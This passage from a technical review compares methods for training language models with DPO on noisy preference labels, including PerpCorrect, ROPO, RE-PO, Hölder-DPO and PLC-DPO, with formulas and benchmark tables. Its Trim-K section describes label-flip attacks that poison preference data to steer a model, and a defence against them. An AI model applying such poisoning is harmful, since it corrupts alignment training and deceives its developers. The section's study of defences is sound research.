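Selective DPO and Huang and colleagues' rule can both be right, because they measure the model at different times. Huang and colleagues look for pairs on which the model is undecided before preference training, while Selective DPO looks for pairs that a model gets right after training on other data. A pair can meet both conditions if the model doesn't know it yet but is able to learn it. Qi and colleagues' rule conflicts with Selective DPO, since the two rank pairs in opposite orders. Of the two, Selective DPO has the larger measured effect and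 a more plausible account of what happens when labels are wrong. But the studies differ in the scoring model, the share of pairs kept and the starting model, so only a test of both rules at equal shares could show which is better.

### Selection and loss with the same information

Developers can sometimes use the same information about a pair either to filter the data or to change the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. They used UltraFeedback, where ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following conflict in nearly 30% of pairs. They labelled each pair by one randomly chosen aspect and trained small reward models to estimate which response was better on each of the others.

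Their loss subtracts those estimates from the margin inside the logistic function. This gives more weight to pairs whose labels the other aspects support and less to pairs whose labels they contradict. Their filtering method keeps the 30% of pairs with the strongest agreement and trains on them with ordinary DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B at two deliberately created levels of conflict.

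| Training | 10% conflicts | 30% conflicts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 21.1 | 16.4 | 33.6 |
| Adjusted loss on all pairs | 24.7 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| DPO on the selected 30% | 26.1 | 24.7 | 18.6 |

The filter did better than the loss and took less than half the computing time, even including the training of the reward models. *(GPU hours refer to the first column's runs.)* In a separate comparison, an AI judge rated the two equal at 10% conflicts and the filter better at 30%. The loss may have done worse because errors in the estimates affect every training step, whereas the filter uses the estimates only once, to decide which pairs to keep. The paper doesn't combine the two, so it doesn't show whether the loss would add anything after the filter.

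### Ties

Near-ties are the clearest example of pairs that one loss can use and another can't. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained some models on clear pairs alone and others on clear pairs plus ties. For translation from Chinese, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they treated the pair with the smallest DPO margin for each prompt as a tie. These ties made up 15% of the data.

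Adding ties to DPO's training data made both translations and summaries worse, even though the preferred response in each translation pair still had the higher score. It also kept the model closer to its reference. Both effects follow from DPO's target margin, which is zero when people are evenly split between two responses, meaning that their relative probabilities should stay as they were. But with a single label per pair, DPO starts by pushing the model towards the labelled winner with a weight of 0.5.

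Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with two older models that allow for ties. In the first, by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a winner only when the difference passes a threshold α:

P(chosen wins) = σ(z − α)

P(tie) = (e²ᵅ − 1) σ(z − α) σ(−z − α)

α is set to log 3, or about 1.10, so that equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The second model, by Davidson, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Each pair then needs a label marking it as a win or a tie.

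With this loss, a tied pair has a weight of zero when the margin is zero. The weight is −0.37 at a margin of 1 and −0.85 at a margin of 3, so training pulls the margin back towards zero, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. For a clear win, the loss pushes the margin up harder than DPO does, with a weight of 0.75 at the start of training.

Ties reduced performance under DPO but not under either of the new losses, and they still kept the models closer to the reference model. Removing ties and modelling them are therefore substitutes. Dropping ties makes sense under DPO, but with a tie-aware loss it adds little task performance and removes their restraining effect. Using a tie-aware loss requires knowing which pairs are ties, and most public preference datasets record only a winner.

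### What open-model developers did

Published recipes for open models mostly rely on how developers build and select the pairs. For Llama 3, Meta trained with DPO only on pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 developers sampled several responses from the current model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for DPO. Chen and colleagues cite both as examples of removing ties. Meta also had people revise responses, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta seems to have intended these edits to create a larger difference in quality rather than a minimal one.

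Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3, used 271,000 prompts, with responses from a range of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the responses, which alone cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response the rejected one. The developers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting model but removed the judge and the large models. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to generate every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version to generate every rejected one. Generating these responses took about 6% of the original compute. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although nobody had checked the labels.

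All four recipes use DPO instead of a loss that corrects for wrong labels. Three reduce errors by choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality. The fourth allows some wrong labels and relies on the larger model being better on average. Picking the best and worst of many responses also produces labels that agree almost perfectly, which is the case Azar and colleagues designed IPO for.

In experiments with DPO, Geng and colleagues varied the pairs in their recipe and found that the chosen response only had to be not much worse than the starting model's own. Above that threshold, the size of the difference between the two responses mattered most. A developer who reuses such a dataset with KTO or APO-zero should first check whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own, because those losses will make the chosen responses more likely either way.

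## Methods that clean the data and correct the loss together

Filters and robust losses set how much each preference pair counts in training. A filter gives each pair a weight of 0 or 1 before training starts, while many robust losses give it a weight that depends on its current margin. The theory behind *PORT*, which weights individual tokens, covers the range between the two. Its ideal weights are proportional to exp(−λ × risk), where risk is the probability that the pair's label is flipped times the size of the token's gradient. At λ = 0 every token counts equally, and as λ grows the weights approach those of a filter that removes the riskiest tokens.

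*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each preference pair a weight and minimises the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is fixed at, say, 80% of the number of pairs. Moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss pair always reduces the weighted loss, so the best weights are all 0 or 1, and the weighting filters out the pairs with the highest loss.

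A filter can judge a preference pair using outside evidence, such as reward models or a few hand-checked labels. A margin-based weight uses only the model being trained, which can't yet tell the better response from the worse one when training starts. For random flips, *PORT* guarantees that mild downweighting helps only once the average probability the model gives to the wrong response in a pair is below the flip rate. That probability starts at 0.5, and until it falls below the flip rate, downweighting removes more useful signal than noise.

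Neither filtering the data nor using a robust loss is clearly better on its own. For Llama-2-7B with 30% of labels flipped, *PORT* reports reward scores of 2.66 for DPO, 3.20 and 3.68 for two filters, and between 3.18 and 3.42 for four robust losses.

### PerpCorrect

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PerpCorrect, a method that corrects the labels before the main training run and works with any loss. It relies on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability, on average, to the tokens of a text.

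1. Train a surrogate, a copy of the starting model, with DPO on about 50 pairs with reliable labels.
2. For every training pair, subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A high difference makes the label suspect.
3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels. They are mirror images around zero, because swapping a label only changes the sign of the difference.
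4. Add the most clearly correct pairs to the surrogate's training data, along with the most clearly flipped ones after swapping their labels. Retrain and repeat with a larger share each round.
5. Swap the label of every pair on the suspect side of the point where the curves cross, then train the final model.

The overlap between the two curves estimates how many labels are still wrong. A developer can pass this estimate to cDPO or rDPO as ε, replacing the value that cleaning made outdated.

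Kong and colleagues tested the combinations with Llama-2-7B on HH_Golden, flipping labels at random. They report reward accuracy, which they describe as a win rate against the chosen responses in the test set.

| Loss | 10% flipped, loss alone | 10% flipped, with PerpCorrect | 40% flipped, loss alone | 40% flipped, with PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 97.5 | 53.2 | 94.9 |
| cDPO | 96.0 | 98.1 | 65.6 | 88.4 |
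| rDPO | 96.7 | 96.0 | 90.5 | 95.7 |
| IPO | 98.1 | 98.7 | 61.6 | 97.6 |

Cleaning with PerpCorrect and training with rDPO are strong substitutes in these results. With 40% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect added 41.8 points to DPO but only 5.3 to rDPO, an interaction of −36.5 points. The ceiling on the score explains some of that. But with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, the combination scored slightly below both rDPO alone and PerpCorrect with plain DPO. It beat both only at 40%, by 0.8 points.

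Combining PerpCorrect with cDPO beat either method alone by about a point at 10% and 20% noise, but at 40% it scored 6.6 points lower than PerpCorrect with DPO. Overestimating the errors left after cleaning could cause this, because cDPO would then smooth the labels more than necessary.

IPO is the only loss that, when combined with PerpCorrect, beat both methods used alone at every flip rate, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that IPO does best when few labels are wrong, and its score at 10% flips supports this. IPO also suits this dataset because the dataset's corrected labels are nearly unanimous.

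However, HH_Golden is an easy dataset for a detector because GPT-4 wrote many of its chosen responses, and 50 examples may be enough to teach the surrogate GPT-4's style. On OASST1, a more varied set of conversations, phi-2 (a 2.7-billion-parameter model) reached 71.3% with PerpCorrect and DPO with 10% of labels flipped, and 68.5% with 40% flipped. DPO alone scored 66.9% and 52.4%, and rDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate. Kong and colleagues report no results for PerpCorrect combined with robust losses on that dataset.

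The method's accuracy depends heavily on having enough clean pairs. On HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 81.4% with ten clean pairs, which is worse than rDPO alone, and 95.4% with fifty. Another 150 pairs added only 0.6 points. The method also requires several training runs of a surrogate model as large as the final one.

### ROPO

ROPO needs no clean pairs or outside model. It alternates between training and filtering, using the loss

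L = c[−log σ(z) + ασ(−z)], where c = 4α/(1 + α)²

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the quantity that Dr. DPO minimises on average at its default setting, and it satisfies Nishimori and colleagues' symmetry condition. With α at its usual value of 14, a pair whose label the model contradicts at a margin of −3 has 0.4 times the weight of a pair at zero margin, compared with 1.9 times under DPO. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight levels off at about a quarter of its value at zero.

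After each round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To avoid losing their prompts, it samples new responses from the model and pairs each one with the original responses, labelling the original as better. For each prompt, it adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data, then trains again.

Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss would make a poor filter. If 30% of a dataset's labels are flipped and 60% of people agree on each of two pairs, a DPO model must come within 4 percentage points of its optimal preference probabilities to guarantee that a wrong label has a higher loss than a right one. With the second term alone, the model can be up to 50 points away.

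The contrast between the two losses is weaker than their optima suggest. An untrained model gives each response a probability of 50%, which is 4 points from DPO's optimum of 54% in this example and 50 points from the other loss's optimum of 100%. With either loss, the filter works as soon as the model favors the better response in both pairs. For any given model, the two losses also rank the pairs identically, because each loss falls as the margin rises.

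The choice of loss can still matter because it affects the model. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, using ROPO and DPO, and examined the 20% of pairs with the highest loss for each model. The share of these pairs with flipped labels was 60% for ROPO and about 34% for DPO.

Their ablation used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback. The scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval.

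| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| ROPO loss, filter and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Adding the filter improved on the loss alone by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.7 points. With 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, switching from DPO to the new loss added more than the filter did, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. The standard error of each score is about one point, so most of these gains could be due to chance. The ablation has no run that combines filtering with the ordinary DPO loss, so it can't show whether the filter and the new loss together beat filtering alone, or whether the two are substitutes.

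ROPO's largest leads came on the Reddit summaries, where Mistral-7B scored 75.8 with ROPO and 49.6 with DPO when 40% of the preference labels were flipped. ROPO already led by 16 points with no added flips, so tolerance for the injected errors can't explain the whole gap. The published version of *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains under four more practical kinds of noise.

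### RE-PO

RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be right and updates the estimate throughout training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. Here the unobserved quantity is whether a label is correct. Each annotator has a reliability η, the share of that annotator's labels that are right, and p is the probability that the model gives to the observed preference. Training alternates between two steps:

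1. Compute the probability that the label is right, w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Train on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, and move η toward the average w of the annotator's labels.

For DPO, p is σ(z), and the net weight of a pair is w − σ(z). This is the weight under the mixture loss that Chowdhury and colleagues set aside, with ε equal to 1 − η. When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, RE-PO amounts to that loss with a flip rate estimated during training.

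When an annotator is generally reliable (η above one half), RE-PO discounts suspect labels but never reverses them. In that case w is larger than σ(z), so the net push is still toward the observed label, however weak. Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns training toward the opposite label, but for such annotators this doesn't follow from the formula.

To extend the method to other losses, Cao and colleagues set p = σ(loss for the swapped label − loss for the observed label). For DPO, this gives σ(z). For IPO, the squared terms cancel, leaving a multiple of the margin, so the "robust IPO" is a robust DPO with a different β and without the finite target that distinguishes IPO. For CPO, the term that rewards imitating the chosen response becomes part of the margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original when a loss doesn't come from a probability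 model. A gain over ordinary IPO or CPO may therefore come partly from the change of loss rather than from the estimated reliabilities.

In one group's tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, RE-PO generally improved DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. *PLC-DPO*, from another group, compared RE-PO with DPO trained on the same data in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. RE-PO's average win rate was 49.2%, no better than DPO. The two groups used different training recipes, so RE-PO's advantage may depend on the settings.

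### Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO is a robust loss that can also serve as a filter. Fujisawa and colleagues wanted the influence of a flipped label to vanish as the model's disagreement with it grows. For one pair, their loss is

L = −(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ)

which gives the pair a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ(1 − σ(z))². At the default γ = 2, a label contradicted at a margin of −3 has 3% of the weight of a pair at zero. This version also meets the symmetry condition.

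Dr. DPO's weight goes to zero at its default setting, although Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO, including Dr. DPO, has vanishing influence. Hölder-DPO's weight falls faster, but it doesn't seem to be the only one that vanishes.

After training, the method estimates the flip rate from the values of σ(z) and flags that share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest σ(z). The next table comes from the film-review test with 40% of the labels flipped. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

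| γ | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were wrong | Flip rate after deleting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 32% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 10% |

The default setting flags few good pairs but misses almost half of the flipped ones. In a separate result on unaltered Anthropic-HH, it gave a flip rate of about 25%, the same as the hand-relabelled figure. But in this test it gave 24% when the true rate was 40%, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On HH_Golden, the estimates were almost exact.

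As a training loss, Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about 5 points on OASST1 with 40% of the labels flipped, for models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. It may be more useful as a filter. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs it flagged from Anthropic-HH and trained phi-2 on the rest, both DPO and Dr. DPO achieved higher win rates than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. In many of the removed pairs, both responses answered a prompt that a model should refuse.

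Using a robust loss to clean the data and then training with a different loss worked better than training once with the robust loss, though it requires a second training run. Cleaning helped every loss tested, so the result gives no reason to avoid a robust loss after cleaning.

### PLC-DPO

*PLC-DPO* allows each label to be clean, flipped or tied. It standardises each pair's margin using a running mean and standard deviation. A high value raises the weight on "clean", a low value raises the weight on "flipped", and a value near zero raises the weight on "tied". The loss uses these weights to combine the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label swapped, and a term that pulls the margin toward zero. Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can reverse a label.

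Training begins with plain DPO for the first 7% of steps. After that, the correction grows stronger, but it stays weak for pairs on which no state clearly dominates. An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model measured what each part contributes, as an average win rate over DPO on four sets of prompts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| Without ties | 57.6 |
| Downweighting only, no correction | 53.4 |
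| Without label reversal | 51.6 |
| Without the warm-up and confidence check | 48.9 |

Correction and weighting together beat weighting alone by 5.6 points. Correcting labels before the model had learned anything (the last row) did worse than plain DPO, which fits *PORT*'s argument about timing. The tie state added only 1.4 points here, but it became more useful when the experimenters replaced 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with exact ties. PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, and RE-PO won 51.6%.

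The broader comparison covers four datasets. These are average win rates over DPO trained on the same data.

| Dataset | RE-PO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 48.0 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| HH_Golden | 50.4 | 52.7 | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| Nectar | 49.9 | 48.5 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 48.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but did much worse than DPO on HH_Golden and Nectar, whose labels are comparatively clean. This may be partly because it always drops a fifth of the pairs. Flipping 30% of Nectar's labels raised ROPO's win rate on three benchmarks from 25.9% to 69.3% and PLC-DPO's from 50.0% to 72.3%. The advantage of a combined method over DPO therefore depends heavily on how noisy the data are.

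A single reward model graded most of these comparisons, usually after one training run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO and ROPO scored nearly the same on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, at 56.8% and 56.5%.

### Trim-K Robust-DPO

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes an attacker who reverses up to K labels to steer the model. It removes the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels were wrong, whereas the methods described so far look for labels that are probably wrong.

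The analysis assumes a log-linear policy. Under this assumption, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, regardless of the model's current parameters. The pair's impact score is the length of that vector, which is the same whichever response is labeled "chosen". Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but reduces their weights, giving the smallest weight to the pair with the highest score.

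The main theorem bounds how far the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data can be from the gradient on the full clean data. For N pairs, with S the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest, the bound is

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first part of the bound covers the bias from deleting good pairs, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Without any defence, the bound is S/N, which is always smaller. If all scores equal 1 and K is 30% of the data, the bounds are 1.03 with trimming and 0.30 without. The formula describes the harm trimming can do but doesn't establish that trimming helps. Trimming helps only if the actual bias from deletion is well below its worst case, and Yang and colleagues say their guarantees do not rank methods.

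In their main experiment, they flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from SHP and measured the divergence from a model trained with DPO on clean labels. The policy was a linear model on sentence features, not a full language model. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This is the best possible case for trimming, because the defender deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped.

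Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, combining trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a divergence of 0.118, which is 9% lower than the 0.130 from the penalty alone. In the highest-impact attack, adding the penalty to trimming made the result worse. The defender must also guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, trimming deletes more good data.

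### Can a model judge its own training labels?

ROPO, RE-PO, Hölder-DPO and PLC-DPO all treat a label as suspect when it conflicts with the predictions of the model being trained. The main objection is that this can also happen when the pair is correctly labeled but hard for the model, or when the label reflects a view that most annotators don't share.

Some direct evidence supports the concern about hard pairs. *PLC-DPO* measured how often a flipped pair gets a higher "flipped" score than an unflipped one, where guessing gives 50%. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the figure was 73%. When hard pairs were flipped instead, it was 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At the 5% rate, the method therefore usually scored flipped pairs as less likely to be flipped than unflipped ones. This would happen if the model's predictions contradicted the original labels of the hard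 pairs, because flipping those labels would make them match the predictions.

The opposite failure can occur when a model memorises a wrong label, because the model's preference then matches the label and the label no longer looks suspect. In RE-PO, every w and every estimated reliability would then approach 1, reducing the method to ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities only for a perfectly calibrated model. Selective DPO avoids the memorisation problem by scoring each pair with models trained on other pairs.

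RE-PO has difficulty with minority views because it assumes that every pair has one true preference and therefore counts a different opinion as an error. It assigns low reliability to an annotator who often disagrees with the majority, and the loss then discounts all of that annotator's labels, including those on unrelated questions. Yet the low agreement that Yeh and colleagues found came almost entirely from such differences of opinion.

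Robust losses can magnify a majority preference even before any filtering. If 60% of labels favour one response, DPO trains the model towards a 60% preference for it. ROPO with α = 14 trains the model towards 88%, and Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 has no finite target. A filter that removes high-loss pairs would then delete mostly labels that favour the other response.

Liang and colleagues discuss this risk. They keep a small share of the DPO loss in ROPO partly because its softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities. They also note that a filter could delete a prompt meant to reduce occupational bias because its label was wrong, so ROPO samples new responses for the prompts it drops. This keeps the topic in the dataset but discards the annotator's judgment, because the new pair assumes the original response is better than the model's new one.

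*PLC-DPO* addresses the broader worry that early mistakes reinforce themselves. The first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, and extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the method detected random flips. Its "flipped" scores also predicted which labels a separate reward model would reject, scoring 78% on the same scale as above. But that reward model also graded the main experiments, and it may share the trained model's biases. On MultiPref pairs, the average weight on "tied" was 0.090 where annotators disagreed and 0.081 where they were unanimous, so the method barely distinguished real disagreement from consensus.

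Evidence from outside the noisy labels is a stronger safeguard. PerpCorrect gives its surrogate 50 clean pairs, although so few can represent only a narrow range of views. Trim-K deletes the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, without assessing their labels. It therefore can't delete a pair for expressing an unpopular preference, but it may delete the clear contrasts that developers of open models try to create.
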